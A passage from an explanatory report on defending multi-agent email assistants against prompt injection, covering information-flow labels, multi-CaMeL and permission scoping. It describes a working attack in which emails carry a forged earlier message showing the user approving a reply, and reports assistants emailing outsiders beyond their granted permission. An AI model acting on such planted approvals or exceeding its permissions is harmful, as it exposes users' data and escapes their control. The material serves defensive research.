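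Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian turn their argument against fixed rules into a short proof. Imagine two inboxes that look the same to the agent even after it has made every check available to it. In one, the request is honest, and in the other an attacker wrote it. The agent must act with the same probability q in both. It wrongly refuses the honest request with probability 1 − q and falls for the attack with probability q, and

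q + (1 − q) = 1

so any reduction in one error increases the other by the same amount. The proof doesn't establish how often two such inboxes occur. A firm can make them rarer with better checks, such as verified senders, its own records or a question to the user.

Recording where text came from does help against forged user approvals. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a model write and revise emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had authorized only reading. The assistant replied to these emails in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The successful emails most often contained a forged earlier message in which the user appeared to approve the reply. The best of these emails also worked on other models, including 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4. A record of the text's source would show that the approval arrived in someone else's email and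 that the user had never written it.

The user can also state limits. In another test, which involved no attacker, a colleague's email contained one request that the assistant had permission to fulfil and another that required it to write to an outsider without permission. The assistant wrote to the outsider anyway in 65% of scenarios with GPT-5.2, 34% with GPT-5.4 and 6% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models treated permission for the first request as permission for the second. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

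The wholesale firm could make delegated replies safer by combining several of these ideas. A separate model could read each email and choose from a short list of request types, such as checking an order's status or getting a copy of an invoice. The software would address the reply to the verified sender and include only records that this sender may read. A customer could then get their own invoice, but a stranger who asked for the customer list would get nothing private. An attacker who had taken over a customer's mailbox would get that customer's records but not those of other customers.

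This works for routine requests with clear owners, but not when a new auditor asks for the accounts or a customer's lawyer asks for a contract, because no label yet permits the disclosure. Those replies must wait as drafts until someone at the firm checks them. The arrangement follows from the published designs, but none of the experiments above tested it on a working inbox.

### Labels that pass between agents

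With six agents, each handover also has to preserve the labels. In the attack on the job applicants' details, the injection lost its untrusted status when the orchestrator passed it on.

Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. Their result covers any system of at least two agents that can handle reasonably flexible requests and in which one tool can return untrusted text. In any such system, some request will let that text change what the system does, even when every agent has its own protection.

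Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into two parts. The first is an instruction, which the receiving planner reads. The second contains any values that came from tools, which the planner can use by name but can't see. In the firm's assistant, the orchestrator would tell the mail agent to send the enclosed summary to the manager, and would put the summary itself in the second part. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so the orchestrator can't put the price list's text in the instruction by mistake. The enclosed values keep their labels.

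The researchers tested this on the AgentDojo tasks that they had divided among several agents. On average across five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded when CaMeL protected each agent separately. The remaining attacks had all passed between agents as instructions, and multi-CaMeL stopped all of them. It lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench slightly more than separate protection did, by a further 3.2 points on average and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

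The rate of zero comes from a limited test. It used fixed attacks that GPT-5.5 had already resisted without any defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues also switched off the policies on who may read what, so they tested whether an injection could add a step, not whether it could change an address in a step that was already planned. Multi-CaMeL can carry the labels needed for such policies, but its protection against a false address for the accountant is untested. The interpreter can also miss some dependencies, for example when untrusted text determines which branch of a program runs, and may then label an untrusted value as trusted.

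A model that summarizes the price list and a contract together can't reliably identify which document each sentence came from, so the software has to give the whole summary the strictest label of its inputs. Over a long task, more and more of the agent's material is labeled untrusted and readable by fewer people. Costa and colleagues mention that the software could work out which inputs affected an answer and regenerate it from those alone, but they didn't use this method in FIDES.

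Stored text needs the same care. If an agent saves an address from a stranger's email in the firm's contact list, the address will look trusted the next day. Ma and colleagues therefore require a value to pass a check when the agent writes it to a record, and that check must be at least as strict as any later check that relies on the record.

The firm must also limit what the agents can do together. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) sets the requirement that every agent's authority be traceable, through each handover, to permission from a person. It warns that a sub-agent with broader permissions than its task needs can do more damage if an attacker misleads it. If G is what the user's request permits, P_1 what the orchestrator may do and P_2 what a sub-agent may do, then for each request

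P_2 ⊆ P_1 ⊆ G

For a mail summary, G would include reading the inbox but not looking up customers or emailing outsiders. The orchestrator then couldn't give the mail agent permission to send the records, no matter what the inbox agent had reported.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong et al., 2026) similarly ties permissions to the purpose of a task. The software that connects to each data source labels the data, so a model doesn't have to guess from the text whether something is confidential. The system treats shared memory and messages between agents as places where an attacker's text can appear, just like an email. In the system that Naik and colleagues attacked, permissions tied to purpose would probably have stopped the database agent from reading social security numbers to answer a question about someone's department, even though the user was allowed to see them.

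Multi-CaMeL's guarantee covers only systems arranged as a tree, in which each agent takes instructions from one other agent and starts afresh for each task. The firm's assistant is arranged this way if the five sub-agents take instructions only from the orchestrator and keep no memory of earlier tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues propose extending the same principle to agents that share a memory, write to each other directly or pass work around in a loop, but they haven't yet built or tested such a system.
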